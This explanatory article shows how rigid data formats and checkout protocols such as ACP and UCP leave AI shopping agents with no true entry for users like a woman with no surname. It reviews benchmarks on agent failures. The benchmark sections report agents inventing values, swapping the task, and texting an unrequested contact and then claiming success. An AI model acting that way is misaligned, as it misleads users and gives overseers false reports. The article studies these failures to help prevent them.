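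Researchers disagree mainly about how much corruption the checks prevented, but both sides accept that the checks excluded genuine beneficiaries. Drèze and co-authors called the economists' summary of the Jharkhand findings misleading and described the policy as "pain without gain". They held to this view despite a brief period when the state used the new transaction records to adjust grain supplies. Muralidharan and colleagues defended their interpretation.

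### Formats that change a value

A correct value can also change before it reaches the record. Spreadsheets are a common cause, because companies use them to move data between systems. According to Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions*, when somebody opens a text file or pastes data, Excel by default removes leading zeros and replaces every digit after the 15th with a zero. The Vatican's postcode, 00120, becomes 120. Indonesian identity numbers have 16 digits, and the last four are a serial number that separates people with the same registration district and birth date. If Excel replaces the final digit with a zero, two of these people may end up with the same number.

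Other conversions depend on where the writer and reader are. The date 03/04/2026 is 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States. In Germany and Indonesia, people write one and a half as "1,5", so a program that treats commas as thousands separators and deletes them will record a 1,5 kilogram parcel as 15 kilograms.

Time zones can change even a date of birth. Some programs store it as midnight local time on that date. Midnight in Hong Kong is 4 p.m. the previous day in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which many servers use, so a second program that reads only the UTC date will put Sulastri's birth a day too early. An airline or bank that compares that date with her passport may then refuse her.

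Two entries can also look identical on screen but be stored differently. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, allows "ý" to be stored either as one character or as a plain "y" followed by a separate accent. The surname Šedivý has six characters in the first form and eight in the second. A program that compares these numbers will find no match, and a strict length limit may accept one form and reject the other. Developers can prevent this by converting all text to one form before storing or comparing it, a step called normalisation.

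### Gene names that became dates

The best measurements of silent conversion come from genetics, where journals publish researchers' spreadsheets and anyone can check them. Excel reads the gene symbols SEPT2 and MARCH1 as 2 September and 1 March. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) examined spreadsheets published in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel files, 704 (19.6%) contained such errors. In 166 of the 987 affected files, nothing else identified the original gene.

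The finding drew wide attention, so Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) tested in *Gene name errors* whether the problem had shrunk. They found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 papers from 2014 to 2020, or 30.9%. Their study covered far more journals than the first, and their software also recognised dates that Excel had turned into five-digit numbers, which accounted for about 16% of the affected files in a subset. The increase from 19.6% therefore does not mean that researchers became more careless. Within the second study, the yearly share stayed between 28% and 33%, so publicity seems to have made little difference.

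Some errors depended on the computer's language setting. The gene AGO2 became 2 August in a few files, probably because "agosto" is August in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. TAMM41 apparently became a date in January on a Finnish computer, since January is "tammikuu" in Finnish. Testing software only in English would miss both errors.

The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC), which approves names for human genes, first tried to teach researchers to change their Excel settings, but concluded that it could not reach everyone (*Summer newsletter 2020*, 2020). Scientists who worked on the genes had mixed reactions to the idea of renaming them, but the committee went ahead in 2019 after several rounds of consultation. MARCH1 became MARCHF1 and SEPT1 became SEPTIN1. *The importance of being the HGNC* puts the total at 27 genes. The committee renamed them even as it was making stable gene symbols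 a priority, which suggests how serious it thought the errors were.

Renaming the genes did not end the date errors quickly. *Gene Updater*, a paper about a correction tool, reports date errors in 28 of 81 files with gene symbols from June 2022. The sample is small, and it may overstate the rate because it comes from journals that a monitoring website had listed as affected. The tool could not repair files in which the old symbols MARC1 and MARCH1 had both become "Mar-01" and no other column distinguished them. *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac* (Fifadra, 2023) reports that Microsoft made settings for disabling the conversions broadly available in October 2023. Users still have to find these settings and turn the conversions off.

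A shop can't change its customers' names to suit the software, as a committee could with the genes. Christopher Null does much the same thing himself, though, by habitually adding a full stop to his surname.

### Visible rejections and silent corruption

A single false assumption may lead software to reject some values and silently corrupt others. Suppose a form expects the month first and a user enters the day first. Of the 365 dates in a year, the form will reject the 221 whose day is higher than 12 and store 132 others as the wrong date. It will store the remaining 12, such as 5 May, correctly because their day and month numbers match. A tester who tries only 25 April will see a rejection and may conclude that the form catches the mistake.

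For each belief, a checker therefore needs to look for both outcomes:

| False belief | Visible rejection | Silent corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Every address has a postal code | The form refuses a blank | The form accepts a made-up code |
| Postal codes are numbers | A digits-only field refuses an Eircode | 00120 becomes 120 |
| Each place has one address | The carrier refuses Jungholz's German code with "Austria" | The parcel takes the wrong route |
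| A phone number always belongs to the same person | A website refuses a new owner because an account exists | Messages reach a stranger |
| Everyone has a correctly linked identity number | An office turns the person away | Officials count a real household as a ghost |
| Identical-looking text is identical | A search finds no customer | The system creates a second record for the same person |

Comparing the stored value with what the user supplied will reveal a missing zero or a swapped date. A recycled phone number will pass this check because the stored number is exactly the one Sulastri gave, and only a reply from whoever now has that number would reveal the problem.

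## Tracing how a rigid field reaches the agent

The shop's database may reject Sulastri's record because it has no surname, and so may the software in front of the database, the protocol that connects shops with agents, and the program that runs the language model. Different organisations control these, so removing the surname requirement from one of them may not help her.

### From database column to response

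Suppose a shop's database defines a column as `last_name VARCHAR(50) NOT NULL`. A last name can have up to 50 characters, and the database rejects any record without one. Other programs reach the database through the shop's API, the set of requests its software accepts. The table shows how the rule passes from the column to the agent and back.

| Layer | Who controls it | What it adds | What it loses or leaves unstated |
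|---|---|---|---|
| Database column | The shop, or the supplier of its software | No record can exist without a surname | Why somebody made the rule |
| Business API | The shop's developers | Checks on form, such as at least one letter | Whether the database needs the rule |
| Published schema | The protocol's authors, or the shop if it publishes its own | Every agent must send the field | Exceptions, and conditions that apply only in some countries |
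| Tool description | Whoever builds the tool: the shop, a payment company or the agent's developer | A label in ordinary language | What to enter for a buyer with no surname, and who will read the entry |
| Decoding | The model's provider, though the agent's developer usually switches it on | The model's output must contain the field | Any way for the model to leave it out |
| Choice of value | The model, guided by its instructions and the user's details | A particular string | Where the string came from |
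| Response | The shop or its payment company | Success or an error | Whether the entry is true |

The rule can become stricter on its way to the agent. Most databases accept an empty string (text with no characters) in a NOT NULL column, although Oracle treats it as missing. The ban on blanks may therefore come from the API, perhaps because a developer took NOT NULL to mean that every customer has a surname. A shared protocol can also impose the rule. If it requires a surname, every shop that adopts the protocol has to ask for one, even if the shop's own database would accept a blank.

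A little set notation shows why a repair at one layer may fail. Let *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on be the sets of entries that the successive layers accept, and let *T* be the set of entries that are true of a given user. If each layer passes the entry on unchanged, the whole system accepts only

*A* = *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ

and the user's value is unrepresentable when *A* and *T* have no member in common. Another layer can shrink *A* but never enlarge it. Relaxing one layer helps Sulastri only if all the others already accept the same true entry.

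A layer can change an entry before passing it on. A shop might connect its old database to a newer protocol with a short program that replaces a missing surname with a full stop. The order would go through with a false surname, and no test of the model would reveal that the program had added it.

### Why forced output leaves no way to say "none"

A language model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the surrounding software picks one. Many providers let a developer force the output to match a schema. The software then works out which tokens could still lead to a valid result, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and scales up the rest. If *p*(*t*) is the model's own probability for token *t*, and *V* is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability of each permitted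 token is

*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*s*), summing over every *s* in *V*

Suppose the schema requires a `last_name` field containing a string. The model has written Sulastri's first name and email, and gives a 90% probability to ending her details there and 10% to starting a `last_name` field. Because the required field is still missing, the software sets the probability of ending to zero, and the 10% becomes 100%. The model may then give `null` the highest probability as the field's value, but the software rules that out too, because a string has to begin with a quotation mark. Almost any text is valid inside the quotation marks, including "Wijaya".

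The model could close the quotation marks at once and produce an empty string, which is valid unless the schema sets a minimum length. This is the closest it can get to "none", but the shop's API may reject it. If the API accepts it, the staff still can't tell whether Sulastri has no surname, declined to give one, or gave one that the agent lost. "N/A" is worse because it may be printed on the parcel.

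These filters check only the form of the output, so the schema has to allow a missing surname. Its author can make the field optional, or keep it required and permit `null`. *MailingAddress*, in the API documentation of the gift-delivery company Goody, takes the second approach for the country, which must be present but may be null. The state and postal code must be strings.

Conversion can also make an optional field required. Some forced-output modes accept only schemas that list every field as required, so the developer has to allow `null` in each optional field. If the developer forgets this for the surname, the model must supply one even though the shop would have accepted the order without it.

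An agent with forced output can still avoid lying by writing to Sulastri instead of calling the tool, unless the developer requires a tool call every time. Without forced output, it could also leave the field out. The shop would reject the call, but the error would at least be visible.

### Sulastri's order under two shopping protocols

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, defines how an agent places an order with a shop. In January 2026, Stripe's *Build the Agentic Commerce Protocol checkout endpoints* required nine of the eleven fields that describe a buyer and a delivery address. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) does a similar job, and Google was the first company to run a live service on it, according to Salesforce's *Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) Integration*. The November 2026 draft of UCP's *Schema Reference* makes all the corresponding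 fields optional.

Suppose Sulastri lives in a flat in North Point, a district on Hong Kong Island. Her agent would fill in the two orders like this:

| Detail | ACP, January 2026 | UCP draft, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's first name | Required: "Sulastri" | Optional: "Sulastri" |
| Buyer's last name | Required: no true entry | Optional: left out |
| Email | Required: her email | Optional: her email |
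| Phone | Optional: her number | Optional: her number |
| Recipient's name | Required, in one field: "Sulastri" | Optional, in two fields: "Sulastri" in the first, the second left out |
| Building and street | Required: her building and street | Optional: her building and street |
| Flat and floor | Optional: her flat and floor | Optional: her flat and floor |
| City | Required: "North Point" | Optional: "North Point" |
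| State or region | Required: perhaps "Hong Kong Island" | Optional: left out |
| Country | Required: "HK" | Optional: "HK" |
| Postal code | Required: no true entry | Optional: left out |

Under ACP, the agent can avoid inventing a surname by leaving out all the buyer's details, which are optional only as a group. But it can't send the email without the surname, so the shop would have no email for the receipt. The delivery address has a single name field, so the parcel could still carry Sulastri's true name even if the agent invented a surname for the buyer's record. Whether a driver notices a mismatch with her identity card would depend on which name the shop prints.

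The postal code is harder to avoid because the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Checkout* reference requires an address for physical goods. Stripe describes the field only as "ZIP or postal code" and doesn't say what to enter for places that have none. The agent could enter 999077, which many shops recommend for Hong Kong, but that would be a guess unless this shop has adopted the number.

The state field is less clear. Stripe describes it as a "state, county, province, or region", and Hong Kong Island is arguably a region, so this may be only a format mismatch. "North Point" fits the city field because Stripe's description permits a district. The courier could still reject it, because some couriers accept only Hong Kong's three areas as cities.

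### Different accounts of the same protocol

A developer who learned ACP from OpenAI's official documentation instead of Stripe's would build a different form. An August 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, whose examples use a protocol version from September 2025, has one required `name` field for the buyer. Sulastri could fill it in truthfully. But if her agent sent that single name to a shop built from Stripe's page, both the first name and the last name would be missing.

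OpenAI's page requires entries in the state field to follow ISO 3166-1, an international standard for country codes, but its sample addresses use "CA" for California, which means Canada in that standard. A shop that enforced the rule literally would reject most of the world's states and provinces, although Sulastri's agent could satisfy it by entering "HK" a second time. For billing addresses, the payment company Adyen refers to ISO 3166-2, the standard for subdivisions of countries, in its *AI agent API integration with ACP*.

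OpenAI limits each address line to 60 characters, while Adyen allows 256. A Hong Kong address with a flat, floor, block, estate and street may fit Adyen's limit but not OpenAI's.

ACP has also changed since January, so Stripe's January table describes an earlier version. By May 2026 Stripe listed a revision dated 17 April as the latest. Magebit, an e-commerce agency that turns the protocol's schemas into code for developers, was still building against that revision in mid-November. A developer would need to check the lists of required fields in the April schema files to know whether ACP still requires a surname or a state.

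Magebit found separate definitions of an address in three parts of the April schemas, and the checkout's definition differs from the one for payment, so checking only one file is not enough. According to Adyen's documentation from November 2026, an agent must send a billing address to obtain a payment token, which lets the shop charge a card without seeing its number. The address must include a name, first line, city, country and postal code, while the state is optional. Sulastri's missing postal code would therefore still block or distort an order through Adyen, even if the shop accepted her delivery address without one.

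The April revision also has no field for the quantity of a requested item, a problem unrelated to the buyer's identity. Magebit reports that the item schema permits only an identifier, a name and a unit price, and forbids extra fields, yet the protocol's own examples include a quantity. A model must therefore either break the schema by copying the examples or leave the quantity out. Magebit advises developers to accept the extra field until the protocol is fixed.

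These defects may affect few shoppers now. Instant Checkout, the ChatGPT feature that launched alongside ACP, had gone live with only about a dozen Shopify merchants when OpenAI retired it in March 2026, according to the payments company Eco. ACP continued, with support from payment companies.

### What optional fields leave open

Sulastri's agent can complete the UCP form without a false entry, but it still has to choose where to put her name. The draft permits "Sulastri" as a first name with no last name or as a last name with no first name, and airlines already differ on which is right. The 11 January edition of UCP's *Schema Reference* (2026) had a better option, a `full_name` field for the buyer, but UCP no longer listed it by the 23 January release.

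A blank surname field is also ambiguous. It could mean that Sulastri has no surname or that the agent forgot to fill it in, and the shop can't tell which from the order. Staff who see many forgotten fields may reasonably decide to reject blanks, and neither protocol has a field where the agent could explain that a blank is deliberate.

The draft formally marks the region field as "Optional" but describes it as "Required for applicable countries", with US states and Canadian provinces as examples. The decoding software enforces only the formal requirement, so an agent could leave out a Canadian province and still produce a valid order. For Hong Kong, the agent has to work out for itself whether a region applies. The Universal Postal Union's model address for Hong Kong has no region, which suggests that it doesn't.

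This is still a large improvement on requiring a region everywhere. The shop can correct an agent's mistake about an optional region, but if the field is compulsory, even an agent that knows a country has no regions can't leave it blank.

### How a shop's own rules bring a constraint back

UCP can make the surname optional, but a shop's database may still require it. In an example from UCP's *Checkout Capability*, a shop returns the error code `field_required` because the buyer's email is missing, even though the protocol makes email optional. The shop has a good reason to require it, since UCP also obliges the shop to email a confirmation of every completed order. But a shop can use the same error to enforce a rule that has no good reason.

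If the shop's database still has its NOT NULL column, Sulastri's order could proceed as follows:

1. The agent sends her first name and no last name, which is valid under UCP.
2. The shop can't store the record. It marks the checkout as incomplete and returns `field_required`, with a path that points to the buyer's last name.
3. The shop labels the error "recoverable", which UCP defines as one the agent's side can resolve, for example by changing its inputs.
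4. UCP's sample algorithm has the agent's software find the field at that path, attempt to fix it and send the order again.

These steps work well for a phone number in the wrong format, which is UCP's own example of such a fix. If the buyer has no surname, though, the agent can clear the error only by entering a false one. It should stop and ask Sulastri, but the sample algorithm passes an order to the buyer only after dealing with the recoverable errors.

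The shop could label the error differently, but UCP's definitions discourage it. The label `requires_buyer_input` is for information that the shop's API can't collect from a program. The API does have a field for the surname, so a developer who follows the definition will choose "recoverable". The definition doesn't consider whether the buyer has anything to put in the field, which is what matters for Sulastri. UCP normally requires the buyer to review the order on a trusted page before placing it, so she might notice an invented surname there.

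A correction on that page may not last. UCP lets the buyer go back to the agent, for instance to add another item, and each update replaces the shop's entire copy of the checkout. If Sulastri deletes the invented surname and her agent then sends an update from its older copy, the surname could return.

The November draft also lets shops formally add requirements. A shop's response can include "request constraints", which list the fields that the next request must contain. An agent can then read the rule instead of discovering it through a rejection. The constraints can express alternatives, so a shop could require either a first name or a last name, which Sulastri can satisfy, instead of both. But the constraints arrive while an order is in progress, so someone who checks only the published schema would conclude that surnames are optional and not learn that some shops require them.

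A protocol can also impose constraints on a shop that never had them. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production*, a guide for shops preparing to go live, includes a test in which a request lacks a required field and the shop has to return an error. If its version of the protocol requires a surname, a shop whose database accepts customers with only one name would have to reject them to pass this test.

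### What the agent learns from a rejection

Web programs answer each request with a numeric status code. Codes from 200 to 299 normally mean success, and those from 400 to 499 mean a fault in the request. Adyen's integration reports business problems, such as a shop rejecting an order, in a separate list of messages, while the agent still receives 200 or 201. In its documentation, Adyen warns developers to check that list every time. An agent that looked only at the status code would fail silently, telling Sulastri that her order had gone through.

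Error messages can lead an agent to enter false information. Adyen's codes include `missing_shopper_name` and `invalid_postal_code`, and ACP has the more general `missing` and `invalid`. All four describe a fault in what the agent sent. None covers a value that doesn't exist, so the shop has no standard way to tell the agent that it can't serve someone without a surname. UCP lets shops define their own codes, but an agent may not know what they mean.

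### What tool descriptions leave out

An agent's developer can't fix the shop's database, but a good tool description could at least include a warning for the model. Stripe's entry for the surname field is "The last name of the buyer", which adds nothing to the field's name. A schema has no standard place for a rule about single names or a warning about identity checks, so these reach the model only if someone writes them into the description.

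Goody's address schema requires a state and a postal code, which is reasonable within the United States, and the description of its country field says, "Only US is supported at this time." A program that checked only the formal schema would accept "HK" as a country and then ask Sulastri for a state. A model that read the description could tell her immediately that Goody doesn't deliver to Hong Kong. Without that description, Goody's developers would also have no record that the state and postal code requirements depend on serving one country.

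Sometimes the tool leaves out the field entirely. Under UCP, an agent announces which features it supports, and the shop offers only those that both sides share. Delivery is a separate extension. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, explains that an agent that announces only the checkout feature receives tools with no fields for delivery or discounts. Sulastri's agent would have nowhere to put her address, and nothing in the tool would indicate that the shop accepts one. The model can't fix this, but the agent's developer can by announcing the delivery extension.

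Model providers also restrict tool names, usually to unaccented letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, so a developer in Taipei can't name a tool in Chinese. According to UCP's documentation, a released version of the protocol's rules similarly excluded hyphens from the identifiers that companies form from their web domains, so a company at example-shop.com couldn't use its own domain. The November draft permits hyphens and the encoded form of domain endings in other scripts, such as the Cyrillic one for Russia.

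### Finding the layer that enforces the rule

Since several layers can enforce the same rule, a developer has to test each one separately. The simplest way is to bypass the model and send each layer four versions of the same order: one without the surname field, one with the surname set to `null`, one with it set to an empty string, and one with "Sulastri" in both name fields. This needs a test copy of the shop's systems, so that no false record reaches a real customer's file.

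If the database accepts a blank but the API doesn't, the shop's developers can probably remove the rule themselves, once they have checked that the courier doesn't rely on it. If the API accepts a blank but the protocol's schema requires a surname, the shop needs the protocol's authors to change the schema. Until they do, the shop can publish a convention for single names, such as entering the name twice.

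If the schema allows a blank but the agent never sends one, the developer should check the exact tool definition the model received, because conversion may have made an optional field required. If that definition is also correct, the cause is the model's instructions or how it fills the field. The developer can also find any intermediate program that adds a surname by comparing what the model wrote, what the API received and what the database stored.

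## Recognising what an agent does when a user's details do not fit

Suppose the checkout rejects Sulastri's order because the surname field is empty. Her agent could respond in at least seven ways. You can usually tell which one it chose from its log, which records every message, tool call and tool response in order.

| Response | What happens to Sulastri's order | Trace in the log |
|---|---|---|
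| Asks the user | The agent tells her that the shop requires a surname and asks what to do | A question, and no new tool call until she replies |
| Reports the obstacle | The agent tells her that the shop can't take an order without a surname | A final message that names the field, and no completed order |
| Retries without end | The agent keeps sending the blank field | Near-identical calls and errors until the agent reaches its step limit |
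| Reformats correctly | After a separate rejection of her city in Chinese characters, the agent sends "Hong Kong" | A new value with the same meaning as hers, then acceptance |
| Alters the value | The agent splits her name into "Su" and "Lastri" | A new value made from hers but no longer true, then acceptance |
| Fabricates a value | The agent enters "Wijaya" as her surname | A value with no earlier source in the log, then acceptance |
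| Changes the task and claims success | The agent buys an emailed gift card instead and tells her the order is done | Calls that don't match the request, and a final message reporting success |

An agent that asks the user, reports the problem or reformats the details correctly leaves either a true record or no record. If it retries endlessly, it wastes time, but the order never goes through, so somebody will probably notice. If it alters or invents details, or changes the task, it can fail without anyone noticing.

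A program that only counts errors can't distinguish correct reformatting from altering or fabricating, because all three appear as a rejection followed by a success. To tell them apart, someone has to trace the accepted value back to its source. If the value appears in Sulastri's messages, her stored profile or an earlier tool result, the agent copied it. If it is a changed version of something there, that person has to judge whether it is still true, which may require knowing how addresses work in Hong Kong. If it has no source, the agent probably made it up. The tool's description is also a possible source, since it may prescribe a placeholder such as 999077.

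Some logs end with no order and no explanation. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, call this "premature termination" and call unjustified repetition a "step loop". Their ten categories of agent failure have no separate entry for an invented value. They found that language models are poor at diagnosing failures from raw logs, and the best one they tried, GPT-5.1, was right only 18% of the time. Their own system, which converts the log into a graph of steps and checks each step against a set of rules, reached 28% to 54% on runs they had deliberately damaged. A company that relies on a model to read its agent's logs would therefore miss many failures.

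Another approach is to inspect the database instead of the log. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) compares copies of the database from before and after a run, and fails the agent for any change that the task's author did not list. An agent that entered "Wijaya" as the surname would fail this check, because the expected record has no surname. In a live shop, though, nobody writes out the expected record for each order, so staff would have to compare the stored entry with what Sulastri told her agent, and the shop may not have that conversation.

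### Format rules and false success in WildAGTEval

Researchers at Amazon and three universities built WildAGTEval to test agents on tools with the awkward features of real ones. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) describes its 86 working functions for everyday tasks such as messaging, shopping and controlling household devices. The researchers added eight types of complication to these functions, in 60 scenarios that can combine into about 32,000 configurations.

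Four types affect what the agent reads before it acts: format rules, functions with confusingly similar names, actions that must happen in a fixed order, and descriptions that omit details such as units. The other four affect what the tool returns: distracting notices, irrelevant results such as advertisements, temporary limits on a feature, and system failures.

The function for tracking a parcel requires the carrier's code, a hyphen and a number, so an agent that knows the carrier is UPS and the number is 16 has to send "UPS-16". Some agents sent only "16". This is a format mismatch, because the correct entry was available and the function's description explained how to write it. The function rejects any entry without a hyphen, so the mistake is at least visible.

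To isolate the effect of each complication, the researchers gave ten models a correct conversation up to the call in question and compared their accuracy with and without the complication. A model succeeded on a turn only if it made exactly the calls needed to do what the user asked. Format rules reduced average accuracy from 66.3% to 58.5%, but the effect varied widely:

| Model | Accuracy without format rules | Accuracy with format rules |
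|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.3% | 54.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.1% | 69.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.9% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 71.7% | 69.6% |
| Average of all ten models | 66.3% | 58.5% |

These percentages all match fractions of 46, which suggests that each model faced 46 cases. If so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed eleven cases because of format rules and Claude 4 Sonnet failed three. A difference of one or two cases between models means little, but eleven failures are hard to attribute to chance. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B also had trouble with different rules, so a developer who replaces one model with another has to check the rules again.

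About a third of turns failed even without format rules, so those rules were not the biggest problem. Irrelevant results reduced average accuracy further, from 59.8% to 47.0%. When complications accumulated over a conversation, performance fell by 34.3% on average.

The most alarming case began with a temporary limit on a feature rather than a format rule. A user asked an agent to text the last person who had messaged them. The agent requested the ten latest messages and got an error message that retrieval was limited to recent history. It could have asked for fewer messages or reported the problem. Instead, it opened the user's contacts, picked John Hill because he "appeared first", sent him the message and reported successful delivery. That report named Hill, so an attentive user would have spotted the mistake, but only after he had received the text.

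In another case, when the list of a user's devices was unavailable, an agent guessed device numbers to play something on the bedroom television. The guesses failed with "not found" errors. *Beyond Perfect APIs* warns that such guesses could reach another user's device.

WildAGTEval's scoring also rewards some substitutions. When weather data for Paris is unavailable, the reference answer is to look up nearby places, and when a description omits a unit, the agent should "infer" a sensible default. Both are reasonable for weather and thermostats, but an agent should not replace a delivery address with a nearby one or make up a surname for Sulastri. An agent's score for working around obstacles therefore doesn't show whether it will leave a user's personal details alone.

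### Format rules written into a schema

Skripko (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models*, tested more narrowly whether models obey a format rule in a field's description. The test, IFEval-FC, has 750 cases. Each user request gives the value in ordinary language, so the model has to convert it, and a program checks whether the result follows the rule. No model scored above 80%. Scores for individual rules show how uneven the skill was:

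| Rule for the entry | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Claude Opus 4.1 | o4-mini, low reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a particular writing system, such as Cyrillic | 46% | 40% | 70% |
| Use a set number of commas | 56% | 52% | 82% |
| Follow a spacing pattern | 88% | 8% | 98% |
| Keep to a word count | 82% | 94% | 78% |
| Mark the text as a title | 94% | 100% | 94% |

The 80% ceiling probably understates how well models handle ordinary forms. The test includes rules that no checkout would impose, such as a set number of commas in an address. Skripko also removed the rules that models followed 90–100% of the time, such as writing everything in capitals, which an airline booking may require. Skripko generated free-text fields for the test so that any format rule could apply to them. IFEval-FC therefore measures how well models handle format mismatches and includes no case like Sulastri's missing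 surname.

Anthropic's newest models at the time often asked the user when they were unsure about a format. To compare all models on the same basis, Skripko told each one to always call a function and never ask for clarification. That makes sense for a test of formatting, but in a shopping agent the same instruction would prevent it from asking Sulastri about a compulsory surname or telling her that the order can't go through. A developer might add such an instruction just to raise the share of completed orders.

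### What models do when a detail is missing

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, summarises a 2024 test called NoisyToolBench. When a request lacked a required detail, models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking for the real one. The explanation offered was that most models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and a plausible value is a likely continuation of a half-completed tool call.

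Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, measured a similar tendency in four models. They first studied the logs of ToolLLaMA, a model trained to use tools, and sorted its faulty entries into five types. They revised the types until three people classifying the same logs almost always agreed.

| Failure type | Meaning | Example from Sulastri's order |
|---|---|---|
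| Missing information | The model omits a value that the task needs | No delivery address |
| Redundant information | The model adds a setting the user never mentioned | A limit of five search results |
| Hallucinated name | The model uses a field the tool doesn't have | `family_name` instead of `last_name` |
| Task deviation | A value doesn't match the user's request | "Wijaya" as her surname |
| Specification mismatch | A value breaks the documented type, range or format | Her city in Chinese characters |

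This classification counts both altered and fabricated values as task deviation, so it can't show which is more common. It does separate errors that software can detect from those it can't. In one of Xiong and colleagues' examples, a tool required an abbreviation for a region, and the user had asked about Australia. Validation would catch "Australia", which isn't an abbreviation, but not "US", which is worse for the user because it names the wrong country.

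Xiong and colleagues then took 600 successful runs for each model and changed the inputs in 15 ways. Six changes were to the tool's documentation, four to the user's request, and five to the results that tools returned. This produced 9,000 altered runs per model, which they compared with the originals.

With a detail deleted from the request, 42–59% of runs contained a task deviation, but only 3–10% had missing information, so the models mostly filled the gap with something else. Not all of these deviations were due to the deletion. GPT-3.5-Turbo deviated in 19% of runs when the only change was to how field names were written in tool results, so deletion added about 40 percentage points. But ToolLLaMA deviated in less than 1% of runs after that harmless change and in 55% after a deletion. A few deletions made no difference because the request still implied the missing detail or the model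 found another tool that could supply it.

Format errors had a different cause. When the documentation gave the wrong data type for a field, 20–24% of runs broke the format rules, while none of the other 14 changes produced a rate above 7.3%. Careful documentation may therefore prevent more format mismatches than a better model would. OpenAI's description of the state field, for example, mistakenly refers to country codes, which could mislead an agent.

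The models in this experiment are old and the data were mainly in English, so the percentages don't describe current agents. The contrast between the causes is more likely to hold, because an agent can learn from better documentation how to write a postal code, but not a detail that the user left out.

### Noticing that a task can't be completed

An agent can only ask or report an obstacle if it recognises that something is missing. Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, tested this with FAIL-TaLMs, a set of 1,749 requests for 906 real tools. They removed an essential detail from 599 requests, for example by changing "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" to "What is the weather?", and withheld a necessary tool for another 575. They then asked each model directly whether it had enough information or the right tools, and counted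 "no" and "I don't know" as correct.

| Model | Noticed missing information | Noticed a missing tool | Completed requests with missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42% | 70% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 6% | 36% |
| Qwen-72B | 8% | 3% | 40% |

Noticing the gap did not lead to a higher completion rate. Qwen-72B noticed it least often but had the highest completion rate. This may be partly because GPT-4o judged whether each response solved the request, and it might have accepted a forecast for any city as an answer to "What is the weather?" If so, guessing raises a model's completion rate, and a developer who chose a model by that rate would pick one that guesses.

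Treviño and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who asks for a translation of "my name" without giving the name. The model translates the words "my name". The tool works correctly, and nothing in its response suggests a mistake.

Of these tests, FAIL-TaLMs comes closest to testing an unrepresentable value, but it doesn't include one. The details it removes from requests exist, so the user could supply them. If Sulastri's agent asked for her surname, she would say she has none, and the agent would still face the compulsory field. The requests with missing tools are more like hers, because no answer from the user makes the task possible as requested. GPT-4o noticed the problem in only 6% of those requests.

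The researchers also let the models consult a person. When a request lacked details, the models asked for help in 21–61% of cases, and their completion rates rose substantially, but human help made little difference when a tool was missing. So an agent that has learned to ask also needs to recognise when the answer hasn't solved the problem, and then report the obstacle.

A later test suggests that newer models still had difficulty asking for clarification. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models on 1,024 tasks based on patterns in real users' conversations. On the tasks that required the model to ask for clarification, Gemini 2.0 Thinking scored highest of the 16 models in the main results, with 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47%. GPT-4o scored 39%, and its successor GPT-5 scored 32%.

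The test, WildToolBench, is better known for its finding that no model got all four tasks right in more than 15% of conversations. Those tasks also covered planning and remembering earlier messages, so the clarification scores are more useful for predicting whether an agent would consult Sulastri.

### Newer agents and long tasks

*AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 270 puzzles modelled on escape rooms. The agent has to use unfamiliar tools, and the input for one tool often depends on the output of another. Each puzzle links between 5 and 25 tools and items. Guo and colleagues classified the errors of eleven models on puzzles with up to 20 tools and items. Ten models made almost no calls in the wrong format, but GPT-5 made between 0.5 and 2.0 per puzzle.

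Guo and colleagues use "wrong format" for a call whose structure is broken, such as one that doesn't identify the tool. A call can have a perfect structure and still contain "16" where the tool requires "UPS-16", so the result doesn't show that format mismatches have almost disappeared. It shows that most recent models can construct a tool call, but it is weak evidence that they put the right values in it.

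Their other measurements are more informative about values. They checked whether a model's entries came from the outputs of the correct earlier tools, and the same check would expose an invented surname. On puzzles with five parts, 77–90% of entries did for most models. On puzzles with 20 parts, the figure fell to 53% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48% for Claude Opus 4.6, and below 20% for weaker models. The remaining entries were guesses or outputs from the wrong tool. A shopping agent might therefore start inventing details late in a long task even though the true ones are in its log.

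The puzzles also show when retrying is useful. After a failed call, the software checks the agent's entries against the right answers and marks the wrong ones, so an agent that responds to each correction gets closer to the right answers. A checkout checks entries only against its own rules for what to accept, so its rejections can only lead Sulastri's agent towards a false surname.

*OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents over a longer period, with 60 simulated days of household, work and financial problems. It covered six systems, including Claude Fable 5.1 and a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An agent might have to notice, for example, that an insurer has listed a paid premium as unpaid, and get it corrected before a deadline. The agents failed in 2,096 of 3,456 attempts. In 1,038 of the failures (49.5%), the agent had obtained all the main facts in time.

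Human reviewers checked the main cause of 1,936 failures:

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The agent did not obtain, combine or retain the necessary information | 30.2% |
| The agent did not take or adjust an available action | 21.3% |
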